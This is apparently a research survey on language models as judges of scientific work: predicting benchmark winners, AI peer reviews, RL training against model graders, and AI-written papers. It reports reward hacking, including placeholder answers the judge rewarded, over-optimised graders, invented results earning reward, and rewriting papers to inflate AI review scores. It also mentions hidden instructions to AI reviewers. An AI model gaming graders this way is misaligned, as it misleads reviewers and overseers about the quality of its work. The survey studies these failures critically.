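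This outcome is easier to score than importance because the same test gave both methods a numerical score. Nobody has to wait for other researchers to notice the work, and fame doesn't change the result. Importance has no common unit, and it depends partly on what people choose to do with an idea years later. A small adjustment to an existing method can top a ranking without mattering much, and a new approach that loses at first may prove more useful later.

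Each judge saw the two descriptions twice, once in each order, and had to choose the right method both times to count as correct. Independent random guesses would succeed 25% of the time.

| Judge | Language-processing benchmarks | Other fields, papers from 2024 on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 20% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to give the answer | 77% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B, best version trained to reason first | 73% | 49% |
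| GPT-5 | 61% | 46% |

The version that scored 49% in the other fields scored 71% on language processing; the 73% came from a different version. By either score, a small trained model clearly beat GPT-5 on the kind of benchmark it had trained on, but had only a slight lead in the other fields.

The 25% baseline also makes the results for other fields look better than they are. A judge that picks at random but keeps its choice when the order of the pair is reversed is right 50% of the time. On the language-processing benchmarks, the trained models answered consistently on more than 85% of pairs. If they were as consistent in the other fields, the best model was right on at most 58% of the pairs it answered consistently. The test in those fields was harder in one respect, because it included near-ties, which the main test left out.

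Leakage could have raised the models' accuracy in the main test. Mule and colleagues kept each method in either the training set or the test set, but methods from the same ranking and years appear in both. The original papers could also have been in the training data of Qwen3 and GPT-5. Rewording the winning descriptions barely changed the trained models' accuracy, so these models weren't relying on exact wording, but they could still have recognised a well-known method from how it works.

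A more serious concern is that a judge can score well by guessing which method is newer, because newer methods usually beat older ones on the same benchmark. Most of the trained models did better when the newer method had won, at least for the pairs with the largest differences in performance. One version sometimes justified its choice by calling a method "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Guessing which is newer would not help a judge choose between two ideas that an AI system had produced at the same time.

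Mule and colleagues also tested their models on pairs that Wen and colleagues had built for a separate study of AI research outcomes. The best model got 67% right, compared with 51% for an untrained GPT-4.1 that could look up papers. None of the ideas had appeared in the training set, so this is better evidence of a general skill. It suggests that training on results can produce a useful filter for ideas whose success a benchmark can measure, though nobody has yet tested this filter inside a system that generates ideas.

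### Good reviews and good forecasts

A reviewer's written comments can be excellent even if the score predicts nothing.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, tested review comments. They used 124 drafts and 134 human reviews, written between 2019 and 2026, from a Harvard service that pays experts to review colleagues' drafts before submission to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high, so the human reviews were a demanding standard.

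Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, wrote two reviews of each draft. It wrote one using the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, and the other using specially written instructions and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the AI reviews with the human ones, and former journal editors judged a sample without knowing which reviews were by AI.

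The AI reviews did much better than the human reviews on every measure King and Worthington constructed. The AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. To check whether the AI judge preferred AI-written text, King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. The editors' judgements are a further safeguard against that bias.

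Earlier studies had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and another of 40 cardiology manuscripts in which two editors preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria. Differences between the models may explain some of the disagreement.

None of these comparisons measures predictive validity. The Harvard service asked its reviewers for comments that would help the author revise, and told them not to concentrate on whether a paper was good enough for a particular journal. King and Worthington didn't measure whether the revisions improved the papers, and they didn't compare the reviews with citations or replications.

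Other studies suggest that good comments and accurate scores don't always go together. The models that Akella and colleagues examined most closely wrote reviews that resembled human reviews in content, though some resemblance is inevitable because both discuss the same paper. No model's scores correlated with human scores at more than about 0.15. Rasool and colleagues measured how well their judge predicted citations but did not systematically test the quality of its comments.

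A developer could reasonably use a model like Opus 4.8 to find mistakes in AI-written papers, because people or programs can check many of the mistakes it reports. The developer would need separate evidence to use its scores to decide which papers matter. The Harvard drafts could provide some, if the model scored all of them and someone followed what happened to each. The outcomes of the 2019 drafts are largely known, but the model may have read about them, and it will take years to learn what happens to the 2026 drafts.

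## Experiments that use a judge's grade as the training reward

A judge that ranks existing papers fairly well may become less accurate once another model is trained to raise its grades. In four recent experiments, a language model proposed research plans or ideas, a second model graded them, and reinforcement learning raised the first model's grades. Two based the grades on papers that had passed peer review or appeared as preprints, and the other two on citations.

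All four experiments used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes four or eight answers to the same prompt, and the judge grades them all. The algorithm then makes the answers with above-average grades more likely and the others less likely. Only grade differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so inflating all the grades by the same amount doesn't affect training.

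### Rubrics drawn from published papers

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to plan research without running any experiments. They reasoned that researchers can often find the faults in a plan before anyone carries it out, as a supervisor does with a student's plan.

A language model, Llama 4 Maverick, drafted the rubrics from research papers. It picked out up to three insights per paper. For each insight, it described the problem the paper's authors faced (the research goal), listed 15 things a good plan must include, and summarised the paper's own solution. A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, cut each list to ten items and kept the best set from each paper. This produced 6,872 training goals from papers accepted at NeurIPS and ICLR. Goel and colleagues built similar collections from medical papers and arXiv preprints.

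One of the goals is to find an automatic way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some of its rubric items repeat requirements in the goal, such as full automation. Others require features that aren't in the goal, such as deciding when to stop revising by comparing successive versions. These features presumably come from the original paper's method, so a plan that solved the problem differently could lose marks.

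The model in training, Qwen3-30B, sees only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model, which also has the rubric and the summary of the paper's solution, grades the plans. Having the rubric makes grading easier than planning, so the copy can give useful grades even though it couldn't have written a better plan. For each item, it checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, which cover faults such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and needless cost. The item counts as satisfied only if the grader finds no violation. The reward is

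(items satisfied / all items) − *p*,

where *p* is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the required format, and 0 otherwise. A plan that satisfies seven of the ten items earns 0.7, or −0.3 if it runs to 800 words. Goel and colleagues added the limit because plans had become much longer in early runs. A longer plan touches on more rubric items, and model graders tend to favour length anyway.

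Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each comparison. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. Its plans scored 7.89 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31 for the untrained model's.

| Criterion | Experts preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Meets the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
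| Likely to lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

This is good evidence that the reward taught the model something experts value, because the experts had no part in the training. All three experts agreed on 33 goals, and on 31 of these they preferred the trained model. This is no more decisive than the 70% preference, because if each expert independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan, we would expect about 34 unanimous votes for it and three against. The experts agreed that the trained model was usually better, but they didn't agree on which goals it did better.

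Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the 73.4% for better outcomes is a forecast. In the Stanford experiment, AI ideas did better in such forecasts but lost their advantage once researchers tried them. The trained model also did worse on clarity and feasibility, which matter most to whoever has to do the work.

The grader also became less reliable as training went on. Goel and colleagues checked it by having Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model, grade the same plans. Both sets of grades rose at first, but after about step 120 the frozen copy's grades kept rising and Claude's no longer kept pace. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the frozen copy's grades. On cost and effort, the frozen copy's grades rose while Claude's fell, and the experts' votes on feasibility suggest that Claude's grades were right. Goel and colleagues caught this overoptimisation with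 the second grader and limited the damage by using the model from step 100.

A test with a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model raises doubts about what the rubric measures. Claude judged that this model's plans satisfied 12.0% of rubric items before training and 29.7% afterwards. Summaries of the papers' own solutions satisfied only 24.1%, even though Llama had written them with access to both the paper and the rubric. Goel and colleagues explain that the summaries were vague and omitted important details. The score therefore depends heavily on how detailed the write-up is, and a vague summary of a real study can score lower than a more detailed but untested plan.

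Training on medical goals raised scores on machine learning goals by 15%, and it raised scores on arXiv goals by more than training on arXiv goals did. Goel and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learnt what makes plans good in general. But it may also have learnt what graders like in general. Only models graded these tests, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

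### Rewarding a match with an accepted paper

Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, used a simpler target. They collected accepted papers from ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2025 that appeared after their model's training data ended, and kept roughly the half with the higher review scores. Language models turned each paper into a research question that left out the solution. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-14B, proposed an idea in response, and a judge gave it 1 if it matched the paper's central method and 0 if it didn't.

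Salimi and colleagues based the reward on similarity to a published idea because language models detect similarity more reliably than novelty. But this reward misses good ideas that differ from the published one. Reviewers' opinions also determine which papers serve as targets, even though review scores barely predict how often accepted papers are later cited.

The model earned the reward in many ways without a good idea. Some of its ideas were far too long, some were very specific but irrelevant, and others were vague and generic. In the most surprising case, the model wrote a placeholder such as "... the answer part ..." where the idea should have been. The judge had the question and the real abstract, so it filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, decided that this idea matched the abstract well, and gave a 1.

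Salimi and colleagues describe the placeholders as intentional, but one accidental reward would be enough to start making them more common. They noticed these exploits by reading the model's outputs during training, and tried more than fifty sets of instructions for the judge.

Salimi and colleagues tested several judges on 177 examples that seven experts had labelled, including some of the exploits. Their final judge consists of three copies of GPT-OSS-120B. Two "analysts" break the idea and the paper into their methodological parts and debate whether they match, and an "evaluator" reads the debate and decides.

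| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One model, asked once | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Numerical similarity of the texts | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Precision is the share of accepted ideas that actually matched, and recall is the share of real matches that the judge accepted. The final judge missed 70% of the real matches. Salimi and colleagues tolerated this because a missed match mostly slows learning, whereas rewarding a false match reinforces bad behavior in the model.

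The judge's perfect precision is based on only about 17 accepted ideas. Its recall and its 78% overall accuracy imply that about 56 of the 177 ideas were real matches and that it accepted about 17 of those. Even with no mistakes in 17, the true error rate among accepted ideas could still be as high as 16%. Salimi and colleagues had also refined the judge on these same examples, which makes the result look better than it would on new ones.

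Matches may also be rarer in training than among the labelled ideas, where they made up almost a third. Suppose only 2% of the model's ideas match, and the judge accepts 30% of the matches and 1% of the other ideas. It would then accept 0.6% of all ideas correctly and 0.98% wrongly, so most rewards would go to ideas that don't match. The judge wrongly accepted none of the 121 labelled ideas that didn't match, but that result is compatible with a 1% error rate.

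For the final test, experts rated ideas for 30 open questions from PhD candidates on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 2.83 | 3.43 |
| Effectiveness | 2.93 | 3.38 |
| Feasibility | 3.29 | 3.13 |

These questions had no published answer to match, so the gains in novelty and effectiveness suggest that the model learned more than how to imitate particular papers. But the comparison favored the trained model, which wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it rated most novel, while the untrained model wrote only one. Salimi and colleagues report no uncertainty for these averages. As with the research plans, the experts gave the trained model lower marks for feasibility, although here the difference is small.

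### Training a judge on pairs of papers

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead of reviewers' opinions. They first trained a judge, SciJudge, on 720,341 pairs of arXiv papers. The papers in each pair were in the same subject category and had similar dates, but one had clearly more citations. SciJudge reads both titles, abstracts and publication dates, reasons about them, and predicts which paper has more citations. Its training reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

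The pairs in the main test were easier than some of the training pairs. In training, the more cited paper had to lead by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total, so a pair with 24 and 16 citations qualified. In the main test, it had to lead by at least 32 citations and have at least twice as many as the other paper, such as 64 against 32.

The largest Qwen3 version, with 30 billion parameters, picked the right paper in 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper whichever one was shown first. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training, and the difference between the two is small enough to be chance.

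The 82.7% would correspond to a correlation of 0.86 if the pairs were random, but they weren't. Assuming, as before, that half a standard deviation doubles a paper's citations, the correlation would be about 0.63 if the more cited paper in each pair had ten times as many citations as the other. That is still much higher than the 0.25 that fits the NeurIPS reviewers, though the comparison is loose because arXiv papers vary more than submissions to one conference.

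Tong and colleagues tested whether leakage, author reputation or broad topic could explain the gain from training. Training raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers that appeared after the release of the original Qwen3 model, which couldn't have been trained on them. It also raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points when both papers in a pair were linked to the same academic, or when their topics were very similar. These factors therefore don't explain the whole gain. But the papers in the post-release test had collected citations for less than a year, so their long-term impact is unknown.

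The judge was also weaker outside its main subjects. Physics supplied 83% of the training pairs. On 160 pairs of biology papers, the 30B version was right 70.6% of the time and a 4B version 56.3%.

### Using the citation judge as a reward

Tong and colleagues used the 4B version of SciJudge as the reward for training an idea generator called SciThinker. Given the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper, SciThinker writes eight proposals for follow-up work, each with a title and abstract. SciJudge compares every pair of proposals, 28 in all, and each proposal's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.

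To test the result, Tong and colleagues had the trained and untrained generators both propose an idea for each of 200 papers. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the better idea by majority vote. The researchers repeated the test with 200 papers from later in 2025. They also trained a second generator whose judge was an ordinary Qwen3-4B model with no training on citations.

| Judge that gave the 30B generator its reward | Wins over the untrained generator | Wins on later papers |
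|---|---|---|
| Trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Not trained on citations | 73.0% | 70.5% |

Citation training probably helped, because the 8.5-point difference in the first test is about two standard errors and the second test gave a larger difference in the same direction. But most of the improvement didn't require it. Two equally good generators would each win 50% of the time. In the first test, training with the ordinary judge raised the win rate 23 points above that level, which is nearly three-quarters of the 31.5-point gain from training with the citation-trained judge. On the later papers, the share was about three-fifths.

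Perhaps the ordinary model had already learned a good deal about what researchers cite. Training against almost any competent judge might also produce more specific and confident abstracts, which other language models prefer. Tong and colleagues could have tested the second explanation by training a third generator against a judge that graded only the quality of the writing. If that generator had also won about 73% of its contests, the second explanation would look likely.

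The evaluators received the same prompt as the reward judge, asking which of two papers would have more citations if both appeared at the same time, so they weren't testing anything new either. Tong and colleagues defend this choice by showing that the three evaluators' majority vote was right on 84.4% of the pairs in their benchmark, but those pairs were abstracts of finished papers. Someone writing an abstract for an imaginary study can promise anything, and a generator trained on thousands of comparisons has more chance than a human author to learn which promises get an abstract chosen.

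### Citations per year

In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) criticise Tong and colleagues' approach for comparing papers with different research goals. They argue that a judge trained this way may reward popular topics or the way abstracts describe results. They trained their own judge on each idea together with its research goal.

Kale and colleagues started with more than a million computer science papers from 2010 to 2024 and sampled 100,000, balanced across years and citation levels. They had a language model extract the goal and the idea from each paper, leaving out the results. They then divided each paper's citations by its age and sorted the papers into five classes, from almost no citations a year to 40 or more. They trained the judge on half of the papers and reserved the other half for the generator, so that the generator couldn't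 exploit the judge's memory of particular papers.

The judge, built on Qwen3-8B, put 48.0% of test papers in the right class, compared with about 20% for guessing and 27.7% for GPT-5 without training on the task. The judge was within one class of the right answer for 90.6% of papers, and its rank correlation with the true classes was 0.756. Because the test papers were evenly spread across the classes, as in other such samples, that correlation is higher than it would be for ordinary papers.

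Using citations per year doesn't remove the effect of age. Suppose two papers follow the same pattern, with 5, 20, 30, 20 and 10 citations in the first five years and three a year after that. One is three years old and has averaged 18 citations a year, which puts it in the "high" class. The other is 14 years old and has averaged eight, which puts it in the "medium" class. Balancing the sample across years should stop the judge from simply favouring recent papers, but it doesn't correct such errors in the labels.

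The measure also doesn't adjust for subfield, topic, author or institution. A 2023 paper on language models had a far larger potential audience than one on database theory from the same year. Kale and colleagues' own baselines show how much this matters. A simple classifier that used only the words of the research goal was right 34.5% of the time, and adding the words of the idea raised this to only 36.2%. The 8B judge may have used the idea much better than a word-based classifier could, but testing this would require training the same judge on goals alone.

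GRPO reduces this problem. All the ideas in a group answer the same goal, so the goal's popularity raises or lowers their rewards together and mostly cancels out. The remaining differences in reward depend mostly on how the judge ranks ideas for the same goal. But each paper in the training data supplied one goal and one idea, so the judge had little or no training in that comparison. Its 48.0% accuracy measures how well it compares ideas for different goals, and it could be considerably less accurate when it's used as a reward to compare ideas for the same goal.

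Kale and colleagues tested the generator on 7,472 goals. They showed each new idea to three OpenAI models, next to the published idea for the same goal, and asked whether the new one was impactful by comparison. "Imitation" in the table is a version of the generator trained only to reproduce published ideas.

| Evaluator | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.45% | 4.80% | 19.90% |
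| GPT-4o | 32.66% | 27.30% | 50.58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.60% | 59.53% | 81.80% |
| Majority | 30.66% | 26.61% | 51.66% |

Every evaluator scored the version trained by reinforcement learning higher, so the improvement doesn't depend on any single evaluator. The rates themselves mean little because they vary so much between evaluators. GPT-4.1 rated a larger share of the untrained model's ideas impactful than the majority of evaluators did for the fully trained model. The results don't show that half of the trained model's ideas are as good as published research, especially since GPT-5.1, the newest evaluator, put the share at a fifth.

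Kale and colleagues also report a score that gives more weight to goals whose published papers were highly cited, but their figures don't fit their definition. If 51.66% of the ideas were impactful, the score would be at least 0.93, even if every success came on the least cited papers possible. They report 0.763, so the unweighted rates are safer to use.

One of their examples suggests that the reward may encourage invented results. The goal was to detect fake faces from several kinds of camera image, and the evaluators judged only the idea from the reinforcement-learning version impactful. Its description includes a named new architecture and a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two benchmarks, but nobody had built the system or run the benchmarks. Kale and colleagues attribute the idea's success to its technical detail, which may well have helped, but the invented result could also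 have impressed the evaluators. This is only one example, and they don't report how often ideas include invented results.

### Models grading models

| Study | Source of reward | Final evaluator | Independence of evaluator from reward | Any idea tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Rubrics from papers, applied by a copy of the starting model | Experts for machine learning; three models for all fields | High for the experts; lower for the models, which used the same kind of rubric | No |
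| Salimi and colleagues | Match with an accepted paper, decided by three copies of one model | Experts on 30 questions; one model on larger sets | High for the experts; moderate for the model | No |
| Tong and colleagues | Predicted citations, from a model trained on pairs | Three models from different companies | Low: other models, but the same question | No |
| Kale and colleagues | Predicted citations per year | Three models from one company | Moderate: other models and a different question | No |

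The two studies with human evaluators provide better evidence than the citation studies. In both, the evaluators had no role in the reward and preferred the trained model overall. The citation studies may have produced equally good generators, but only other language models have judged their ideas.

A stronger model from another company is a useful check on a weak grader, as Claude was for Goel and colleagues. It would also have caught the placeholders, provided it didn't fill them in itself. But it can't reveal biases that most language models share, such as a tendency to favour technical detail. When Goel and colleagues compared their three-model jury with the experts, the two majority verdicts agreed with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.297. Both favoured the trained model on average, so the jury was informative about which model was better. It was a poor guide to which of two particular plans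 was better, and training on a judge's grade relies on thousands of judgements of that second kind.

The final evaluators were also not fully independent of the models they evaluated. In Goel and colleagues' study, Claude 4 Sonnet filtered the rubrics and helped to choose when to stop training, then served on the final jury. Salimi and colleagues used a larger Qwen2.5 model to evaluate ideas from a smaller one. They had a good reason, since they wanted an evaluator that couldn't have been trained on the test papers, but the two models may favor similar ideas.

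The most direct check would be to carry out the ideas, but none of the four studies did. At the Stanford experiment's cost of about $2,700 per project, researchers could carry out 64 ideas from a trained generator and 64 from an untrained one for about $350,000, with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in the results. Tong and colleagues suggest implementing some of their ideas in future work.

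### What citations fix and what they leave

A judge trained on citations learns from what researchers did with a paper instead of what three or four reviewers expected, so it avoids the reliance on human reviews in step 2 of the argument against model judges. Citations reflect the decisions of many more people, and they exist for papers that reviewers rejected or never saw. Tong and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn to predict citations fairly well, at least over short periods and for papers whose citation counts clearly differ.

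The change is smaller than it may seem, because papers get citations and reviewers' approval for some of the same reasons. Without any training on review scores, SciJudge's 30B version picked the higher-rated of two ICLR submissions 88.5% of the time. The pairs were very easy, typically about six points apart on a ten-point scale, and the untrained model was already right 76.8% of the time. The trained model also identified which of two papers had attracted much more attention online 86.3% of the time. Tong and colleagues present both results as evidence that scientific taste transfers between measures, but the results are equally consistent with the judge having learnt what attracts attention from reviewers, readers or the press.

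Citations are also a poor guide to whether findings replicate, at least in the social sciences. Tong and colleagues matched papers by topic when they trained the judge, which removes part of the advantage of a fashionable subject. But the generator's instructions allow it to leave the original paper's topic and introduce entirely new problems, so a proposal can still win its comparisons by choosing a more popular topic.

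The generator can exploit the judge's mistakes even if the judge learnt from citations rather than reviews. No generated idea received a citation during training, so the reward was always a fixed judge model's prediction.

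## Model reviewers facing AI-written papers

Researchers have mostly tested model reviewers on papers that people wrote. The same score may mean something different for an AI-written paper, but a developer who uses a model reviewer's scores to reward such papers assumes that it doesn't. When people write papers, polished prose and a confident account of the results take effort, so they may be a sign of careful work. A language model can produce both for any paper, good or bad.

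In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference. They took 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics. For each one, a system built on two DeepSeek models wrote a competing paper from the original's keywords. A review system, also built on DeepSeek, played three reviewers and an area chair. It accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6 out of 10.

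The writing system ran no experiments. Li and colleagues thought real experiments would take too long and the models were too weak at coding, so the system predicted the results and reported them as findings.

| | Human papers | AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Won the comparison on the same keywords | 26% | 66% |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |

The other 8% of comparisons were ties. The average scores differ by only 0.28 points, but this changed many decisions because many papers scored close to 6. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 also gave the AI papers higher average scores on the three topics where Li and colleagues tested these models, so the result isn't just due to DeepSeek giving its own writing higher scores.

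The same review system had done reasonably well on human papers. Li and colleagues first tried it on 50 accepted and 50 rejected papers from ICLR 2025. Its decisions matched the conference's for 73.7% of them, and its scores correlated at 0.50 with the human scores. The sample left out papers with middling scores, which raises the correlation. If the scores in this sample were spread as widely as those in Huang and Zhou's, the correlation among ordinary submissions would be about 0.3. So a model reviewer can be somewhat informative about human papers and still give AI papers an undeserved advantage.

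### Were the AI papers better?

The AI papers may have deserved their higher scores, so Li and colleagues asked people to compare the 15 pairs with the largest score differences. In these pairs, the AI papers averaged 6.5 and the human papers 5.68. The judges were 13 people with graduate training in computer science, including three co-authors of the study. Two of them judged each pair without knowing which paper was AI-written. Li and colleagues removed the figures and appendices from the human papers to avoid giving this away.

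The judges preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgements (56.7%) and the AI paper in 10 (33.3%), with three ties. If they had no preference, a lead at least this large in either direction would occur about a quarter of the time, so the check doesn't show that the human papers were better. It is stronger evidence that people didn't share the model's preference for the AI papers. If they had favoured the AI paper even 60% of the time, they would have chosen it ten times or fewer in only about 1% of such tests.

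The check covered only 15 of the 100 pairs, and only seven of the 13 judges had ever reviewed a paper. It also favored the AI papers, because the human papers were missing their figures and the judges accepted the AI papers' invented results as real. A reader who knew that nobody had run the experiments would presumably have rejected all 15 AI papers.

Style seems to explain much of the model's preference for AI papers. When Li and colleagues had a language model rephrase human papers without changing their content, scores rose as it rephrased more of the text. Rephrasing 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94, almost as much as the gap between human and AI papers. Scores also correlated with text features such as length and variety of vocabulary, but this is weaker evidence. The AI papers differed from the human ones in these features and also scored higher, so the correlations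 would appear whatever caused the higher scores.

The rephrasing test suggests that the bonus for AI papers varies with the wording, so training could increase it without improving the research. A developer who compared only AI papers could ignore the bonus if it were the same for all of them.

The model reviewer may also give papers lower scores for being candid about their problems. Human papers with more words such as "bias", "risk" and "limitation" in their abstracts scored lower, while AI papers with more of these words scored higher, but the AI papers described such problems in more positive language. About 5% of the human papers were still below the threshold after five rounds of revision, and Li and colleagues argue that the model undervalued them. But ICLR's reviewers had given these papers only about 5 out of 10, and the conference had accepted only one, so most of them may have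 been weak.

### Rewriting a paper to raise its score

Li and colleagues also had a model revise the rejected papers to address the criticisms from DeepSeek-R1, the model that had rejected them. The next table shows the average scores of the 22 rejected AI-written papers before and after one revision. The other three models scored both versions later.

| Reviewer | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
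| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.79 | 6.09 |
| Qwen3 | 6.01 | 6.20 |
| GPT-4o | 6.07 | 6.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6.10 | 6.10 |

The gain was largest for DeepSeek-R1. Regression to the mean probably explains part of it, since these papers were selected because DeepSeek-R1 had given them low scores. The revisions also addressed DeepSeek-R1's own criticisms. The other reviewers' gains, which average about 0.1 points, are a better estimate of how much the papers improved as judged by models.

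Two co-authors judged that the revisions made real improvements on 81 of the problems that rewriting could fix. They give this as 46.55% of 174, but the counts in their appendix add up to 194, which would make it 42%. Rewriting could not solve another 56 problems, which needed new work such as a comparison with another method.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested whether AI rewriting could raise the AI review scores of 60 randomly chosen papers from ICLR 2026. They gave a model each paper's source file and an AI review of it, and asked it to rewrite the paper to score 10. The model had to keep every figure and table and stay within 5% of the original length. Each rewrite cost about $0.25. Across all 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, scores rose by an average of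 0.45 points out of 10.

Because the papers were a random sample, regression to the mean can't explain this gain. The rewritten papers contained no new experiments, but they used more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and more emphatic words, such as "robust". Baumann and colleagues found some substantive changes, but most were interpretations that the results didn't support. Clearer explanations may account for part of the gain, and having experts rate both versions blind would help show how much.

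How much rewriting raises a paper's score from an AI reviewer seems to depend on which model rewrites it. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), rewrites by Claude Opus 4.8 raised scores by an average of 0.29 points under ordinary reviewing instructions, while rewrites by GPT-5.5 raised them by only 0.02. A single rewrite is therefore an unreliable way to raise a score, though reinforcement learning can try thousands of rewrites.

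Conferences forbid authors from hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, but some authors have done it. Rewriting a paper with AI is harder to police because most conferences let authors use AI to improve their prose.

### Reviewers that agree with each other

Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviewers resemble one another too closely. On a scale of similarity in content and wording, where 1 means identical, human reviews of the same paper averaged 0.811 and AI reviews 0.882. The AI reviewers also reused stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

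Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that part of this similarity arose because every AI reviewer had the same instructions. They therefore also examined all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, 21% of which a detection program had labelled as AI-generated. The labelled reviews came from many people, who presumably used different models and instructions. Across different papers, these reviews were again more alike than the others, but only slightly (0.486 compared with 0.467).

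The scores are more relevant to a developer than the wording. AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and at 0.15 with human scores. The AI reviewers evidently responded to something in the papers that the human reviewers mostly didn't. They may share an error, or they may be picking up a sign of quality that people miss. Baumann and colleagues had no later outcomes for these papers, so they can't tell which.

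They compared the scores with the conference's decisions on 8,015 papers that had both human and AI-generated reviews. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the human average was higher for the accepted paper 82% of the time, and the AI average 71% of the time. The comparison favours the human scores if area chairs gave less weight to reviews that looked AI-generated. Some reviewers may also have chosen the score themselves and used a model only to write the text. Acceptance is itself a human judgement, so the comparison doesn't show which scores would better predict impact.

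Baumann and colleagues conclude that today's systems shouldn't write reviews, partly because one trick can work on many models at once. In their tests, the same kind of rewrite did raise scores from all three reviewing models. They also argue that human reviewers' errors overlap less than models' do, but they didn't measure the overlap among humans.

### When people judge AI research

Human reviewers have assessed a few AI-written papers, and Kirgis and colleagues list two systems whose papers did well. AI Scientist-v2, built by Sakana AI, ran experiments and wrote three papers for a workshop at ICLR 2025, where authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana AI withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Zochi, built by Intology, had a paper accepted at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, though people helped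 prepare the manuscript and respond to reviewers.

These results show that an AI system can write a paper that human reviewers approve, but not how often it would. AI Scientist-v2 succeeded in one of three attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. A workshop is also an easier test than a main conference.

Developers may also report only the acceptances, a practice that Kirgis and colleagues criticise. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of at least one success. Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried a different test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing time. An author of each submission then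 led the grading of the agent's paper on the same question.

One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from a model's training data. The first paper got 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the second got 1 ("Strong Reject"). The agents had done all the engineering, and the graders thought their early hypotheses were reasonable. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too quickly and settled for negative results that the evidence didn't support.

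The copy of the model that reviewed the agents' drafts mostly returned "Weak Reject", a milder verdict than the experts gave. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. The model reviews listed the flaws the experts considered fatal among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

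Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer this critical could provide a useful training signal. But they also point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. To test whether the model can recognise good research, someone would have to give it good and bad papers on the same questions, and the human originals would be an obvious place to start.

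Two cases are weak evidence of how often agents fail, since a system that wrote acceptable papers half the time would still fail on both questions a quarter of the time. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach after spending months on the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But a second run on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same faults, and the experts' objections were specific enough for other researchers to check. The cases are most useful as a description of how these agents went wrong in mid-2026. Neither the cases nor the workshop result shows what later researchers would have thought of the papers.

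### Model reviews at full conference scale

Conferences now use model reviewers on a far larger scale than any of these experiments. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that AAAI added one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers for its 2026 conference. The system checked each paper in five stages, from presentation to significance, and could run code and search the web. It then criticised and revised its own review. It reviewed all the papers in less than a day, for under $1 each.

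In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest lead, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was for spotting technical errors. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues, the same fault that misled the agents in the shadow evaluations. Only 13.8% of the committee members said an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

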